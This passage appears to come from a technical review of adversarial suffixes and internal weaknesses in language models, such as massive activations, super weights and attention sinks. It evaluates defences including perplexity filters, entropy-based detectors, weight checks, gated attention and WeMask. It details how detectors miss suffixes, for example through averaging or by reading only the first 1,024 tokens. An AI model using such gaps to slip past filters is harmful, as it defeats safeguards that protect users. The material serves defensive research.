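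Qin's ranking doesn't show that the two kinds of fragility are connected. The critical units are those that react most strongly to noisy input, but the noise is added directly to the tokens' vectors and produces vectors that don't belong to any real token. A user can only choose tokens from the model's vocabulary, and in a chat model can't replace the start-of-text marker, so a strong reaction to the noise is no evidence that a suffix could have the same effect. The massive activations in Llama 2 also barely vary between ordinary texts, which suggests that text normally has little influence on them.

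Removing the critical units was also more reliable than searching for suffixes. It ruined performance on every benchmark in Qin's tests of the three large models, whereas most of the suffix searches against Llama 2 failed on the prompts they were meant to break.

None of these studies measures both kinds of fragility in the same set of models. Qin's 21 models would suit such a test because their internal fragility varies so much. An experimenter could run the same suffix search on each model, optimizing for nonsense output without targeting a particular neuron. If such suffixes work by disabling the critical units, Gemma-7B should be among the easiest models to break with text and Qwen2.5-32B among the hardest. If the models' ranking by vulnerability to suffixes is unrelated to their ranking by internal fragility, the suffixes probably exploit something else.

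## How to detect the attack and reduce the dependence

A suffix and a damaged weight need different defences. The suffix is part of the prompt and leaves the network unchanged, so a service can look for it before the model answers. An operator can find a damaged weight only by checking the weights or the values they produce. Developers could also design models that don't depend on a few huge values. Nobody is known to have tried any of these measures on the suffixes from the attack study, so the evidence comes from other attacks and from tests of normal performance.

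### Filtering prompts by perplexity

A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute the perplexity of each incoming prompt and rejects prompts above a threshold. The suffixes in the attack study mix code fragments, broken words and stray symbols, so their perplexity should be very high.

However, an average over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix. Suppose a document has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by 20 suffix tokens with a probability of 1/5,000. The perplexity is 20 without the suffix and only about 35 with it. If the filter instead splits the text into windows of 10 tokens and scores the worst window, the suffix raises the score from 20 to 5,000.

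*SCI-Defense* (2026), a defence for AI search rankings, uses windows of this kind and computes the probabilities with the smallest GPT-2. It reads only the first 1,024 tokens of a text, so it would miss a suffix at the end of a longer document.

The threshold determines how many harmless prompts the filter rejects. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) describes a filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of 735 real prompts and caught every attack made of random characters, but missed a third of those written to look more natural. If attacks are rare, most of the prompts such a filter flags can be harmless. A service that receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, would wrongly flag about 10,000 prompts and catch at most 100 attacks.

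Some legitimate input, such as code, web addresses or mathematics, can also look improbable and set off the filter. Raising the threshold to let it through also lets more attacks through.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers tested a perplexity filter against attacks that tricked Gemini 2.0 into sending out private data. The best attack string from each of three methods still succeeded in 65 to almost 100 percent of cases. One of these methods adds random tokens to a readable instruction, much like a garbled suffix, and its best string succeeded in 98 percent of cases. Attacks designed to get past the filter were on the whole no better, succeeding in 62 to 75 percent of cases, which suggests that the filter did little to stop the original attacks.

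### When harmless prompts are just as unusual

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) set a deliberately hard test for six models, including both sizes of Llama 2 from the attack study. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes meant to get past safety training and 1,012 harmless prompts, many of them multilingual, whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks.

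Whole-prompt perplexity did not separate attacks from harmless prompts in this test. A random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt between 46 and 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. This result was almost inevitable because the harmless prompts were matched to the attacks. Only 200 of the attacks came from greedy coordinate gradient search and its variants, which produce the most garbled text, so a perplexity filter should do better against the suffixes in the attack study. The test is more useful for measuring false alarms on legitimate prompts that look strange.

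Windows helped, and the best size for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 15 tokens. The published scores imply that a filter with this window size caught about 83 percent of the attacks but also wrongly flagged about 42 percent of the harmless prompts.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose a detector that looks for a lasting change within the prompt instead of a single bad stretch. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

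1. Compute the entropy at every token of the system prompt, and take the median as the normal level.
2. For each token of the user's message, compute how far the entropy lies above or below that level, in units of its usual spread. Call this Z.
3. Keep a running total W, which starts at zero. At each token, add Z, and reset W to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold.

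Suppose the first three tokens have Z values of −0.5, 0.3 and −0.4, and a suffix adds three more with values of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5. The total W after each token is 0, 0.3, 0, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.6. With a threshold of 3, the detector raises the alarm at the sixth token. W was last zero at the third token, so the detector correctly places the start of the suffix at the fourth.

On the same Llama 2 model, the scores imply that this detector caught about 84 percent of the attacks and flagged about 22 percent of the harmless prompts. The running total worked even better when it used each token's improbability instead of entropy, so the older filter's weakness seems to come more from its fixed windows than from perplexity itself. But the running total lost its advantage over windows when Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without using the kind of attack they then tested. The same could happen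 with a suffix optimised to make the model produce nonsense, which would also be a new kind of attack for the detector.

The attacker wants to deny the user an answer, and a filter that blocks the whole prompt has the same effect. If someone has hidden a suffix in a document that an assistant should summarise, it would be better to remove the suspicious part and summarise the rest. A detector that finds where the suffix begins is therefore more useful here than one that only accepts or rejects the whole prompt.

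### Monitoring the running model

Zhao and colleagues suggest, based on a few example plots, that the average indirect effect (AIE) of coordinate 2100 could reveal adversarial prompts. They give no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the adversarial prompts in the plots had suffixes meant to bypass safety training, not to produce nonsense.

The AIE would probably be a poor way to detect nonsense, because it depends on how certain the model is of its first token and not on whether the answer makes sense. Suppose a suffix gives the model a 0.95 probability of beginning its answer with an opening bracket, and zeroing the coordinate lowers this to 0.01. The AIE is then 0.94, which looks normal even if the answer is nonsense. A harmless request whose answer could begin in many ways would get a low AIE and might set off a false alarm.

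The check also nearly doubles the computation needed to read each prompt. The software has to run the 13-billion-parameter model a second time with the coordinate at zero, and although it can reuse the first three layers, it must repeat the other 37.

A monitor could read the coordinate's value directly, without a second run. It would only need the values from the user's text onwards, since a suffix can't change the earlier ones. It could also look for massive activations at tokens that normally have none, which would catch the failure caused by repeating one word hundreds of times. It is unclear whether either check would reveal a nonsense suffix, because nobody has established how the suffix works.

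### Holding the large values constant

Another idea is to fix the massive activations at their usual values. After the fourth layer of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the software would overwrite coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token with their averages. This does almost no harm in normal use. When Owen and colleagues fixed massive activations at their averages in 17 models, perplexity on WikiText never rose by more than 0.02.

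This looks redundant as a defence against a suffix, though, because the causal mask already keeps the added text from changing the massive activations in either size of Llama 2.

Fixing the values could help when a hardware fault changes them. If the fault is in a super weight, the repair would be only partial, because when Yu and colleagues removed such a weight, restoring the massive activation recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

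A more relevant defence would hold coordinate 2100 at ordinary values on the suffix's tokens, which is the experiment described earlier of putting the value back. If this made the answers sensible again, it would both show how the suffix works and stop it. It might also damage normal answers, since the coordinate's values at ordinary tokens vary with the text.

### Checking the stored weights

An operator can check whether someone has altered a model file by computing its hash, a short string derived from every bit of the file, and comparing it with the one the developer published. Changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. A match shows that the file is the one the developer released, but it doesn't rule out a Trojan that was in the weights before the developer computed the hash. The check also can't detect a fault that occurs after the model has been loaded. To catch those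 faults, the operator would have to keep checking the copy in memory, which takes up about 26 gigabytes for a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights.

Checking only the parameters known to be vital takes much less computation. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one could protect the published super weight and the 81 learned scales that normalisation applies to coordinate 2100, two for each layer and one at the end. A spare copy of these 82 parameters takes up 164 bytes, at two bytes each. Before every answer, the software could compare the parameters with the copy and restore any that had changed.

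Spare copies of the super weights would not be enough on their own, because a flipped bit can also make an unimportant weight destructive. In the half-precision format, flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small number by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Rejecting any weight outside the original range would catch that jump. It would miss a super weight that had become zero, so the spare copies are still needed for that fault. Neither defense helps against a suffix, which doesn't change any weights.

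### Giving attention its own constant

The measures so far leave the model's dependence on a few values in place. Sun and colleagues tried to prevent it from developing. They gave every attention head an extra key k′ and an extra value v′, which the model learns in training and which are the same for every text:

Attention(Q, K, V; k′, v′) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′ᵀ]

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each query. The square brackets add k′ to the keys and v′ to the values, as if they belonged to one more token. This gives the model a place to put spare attention without building a huge activation into the first token.

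The small GPT-2 model trained this way developed no massive activations and performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and as one with an extra learned token at the start of every text. Its largest values grew only gradually from layer to layer.

A model with the dimensions of the larger Llama 2 would have about 410,000 numbers in these constants, spread over 1,600 heads. Damaging any one number should have little effect, but nobody has trained such a model to test this.

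The method doesn't always work. When Owen and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, the massive activations shrank as expected, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the extra keys and values did not reduce the massive activations at all.

They also tried two other changes on this model. Variance rescaling keeps the spread of the weights close to a target during training. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a curve that flattens large values.

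| Change | Largest value | Median value | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Extra keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Extra keys and values, with rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic Tanh, with rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

Rescaling alone still leaves massive activations by the usual definition, since an activation of 235 is more than 1,000 times the median. The last three changes remove them.

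But attention stayed concentrated in every version, either on the first token or on the extra key. Even the models with Dynamic Tanh had a sink, though a weaker one, and they have no normalisation step in which one huge value could shrink the others. Normalisation may therefore explain how Llama 2 forms its sink, but sinks can also form without it.

### Gates and masks

A gate deals with spare attention differently. In Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, each attention head can turn its own output down:

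Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the head's output, X is the normalised hidden state of the current token, and W is a learned matrix. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. If the head's output is (4, −2) and both entries of XW are −3, both gate values are about 0.05, and the output shrinks to (0.19, −0.09). When a head's output isn't useful, the gate can shrink it to near zero, so the head doesn't need to attend to a harmless token instead.

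The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, compared over 30 variants in models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. These are results for the larger one:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest value, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the value vectors instead | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, but the same for every token | 36.4% | 471 |
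| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate evidently has to be able to close almost completely and has to depend on the current token. The gate on the value vectors removed most of the huge values but left nearly a third of the attention on the first token, so here too the sink partly remained without them. With an average of 94, some layers could also still have values above 100.

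Unlike the extra keys and values, the output gate improved the model, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. It added less than 2 percent to the running time. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt it apart from security. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models, and Alibaba later used gated attention in Qwen3-Next. Qiu and colleagues don't report zeroing the largest remaining values, so their results don't show whether a gated model still depends on a few coordinates.

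For existing models, Shi and colleagues propose WeMask, a mask that weakens the sink without further training. Starting at the layer where massive activations emerge, it picks the coordinates with the largest learned normalisation scales and sets them to zero in the first token's input to each attention block. The hidden state itself is not masked, so the massive activation remains for later layers.

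In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking a tenth of the coordinates raised the average score on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9, while masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. Training the model with all of them masked gave a score of 62.2, so a model can largely learn to do without this input.

One of their comparisons roughly repeats the older ablations. Performance dropped substantially when they masked the coordinates with the largest values instead of those with the largest scales. Qwen3-4B therefore still seems to depend on its largest values, and WeMask weakens the sink without removing that dependence.

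### Why smaller values don't prove robustness

None of these designs has been shown to defend against attacks made through text. A suffix that confuses the model about whose turn it is, or that looks like code to be continued, could work just as well on a model without massive activations. Gates might even give an attacker a new target, because a gate depends on the current token's hidden state, which earlier text can influence through attention, whereas a suffix cannot change the first token's key in Llama 2.

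The gated models would make a good test, because Qiu and colleagues trained versions with and without the gate on the same data. An experimenter could search for suffixes that make each version write nonsense, without targeting any coordinate, and compare how often the searches succeed. If they succeeded less often on the gated version, massive activations or the sink would probably be part of the weakness. Equal success rates would suggest that the suffixes work some other way, and that removing the huge values mainly protects against damage done inside the model.
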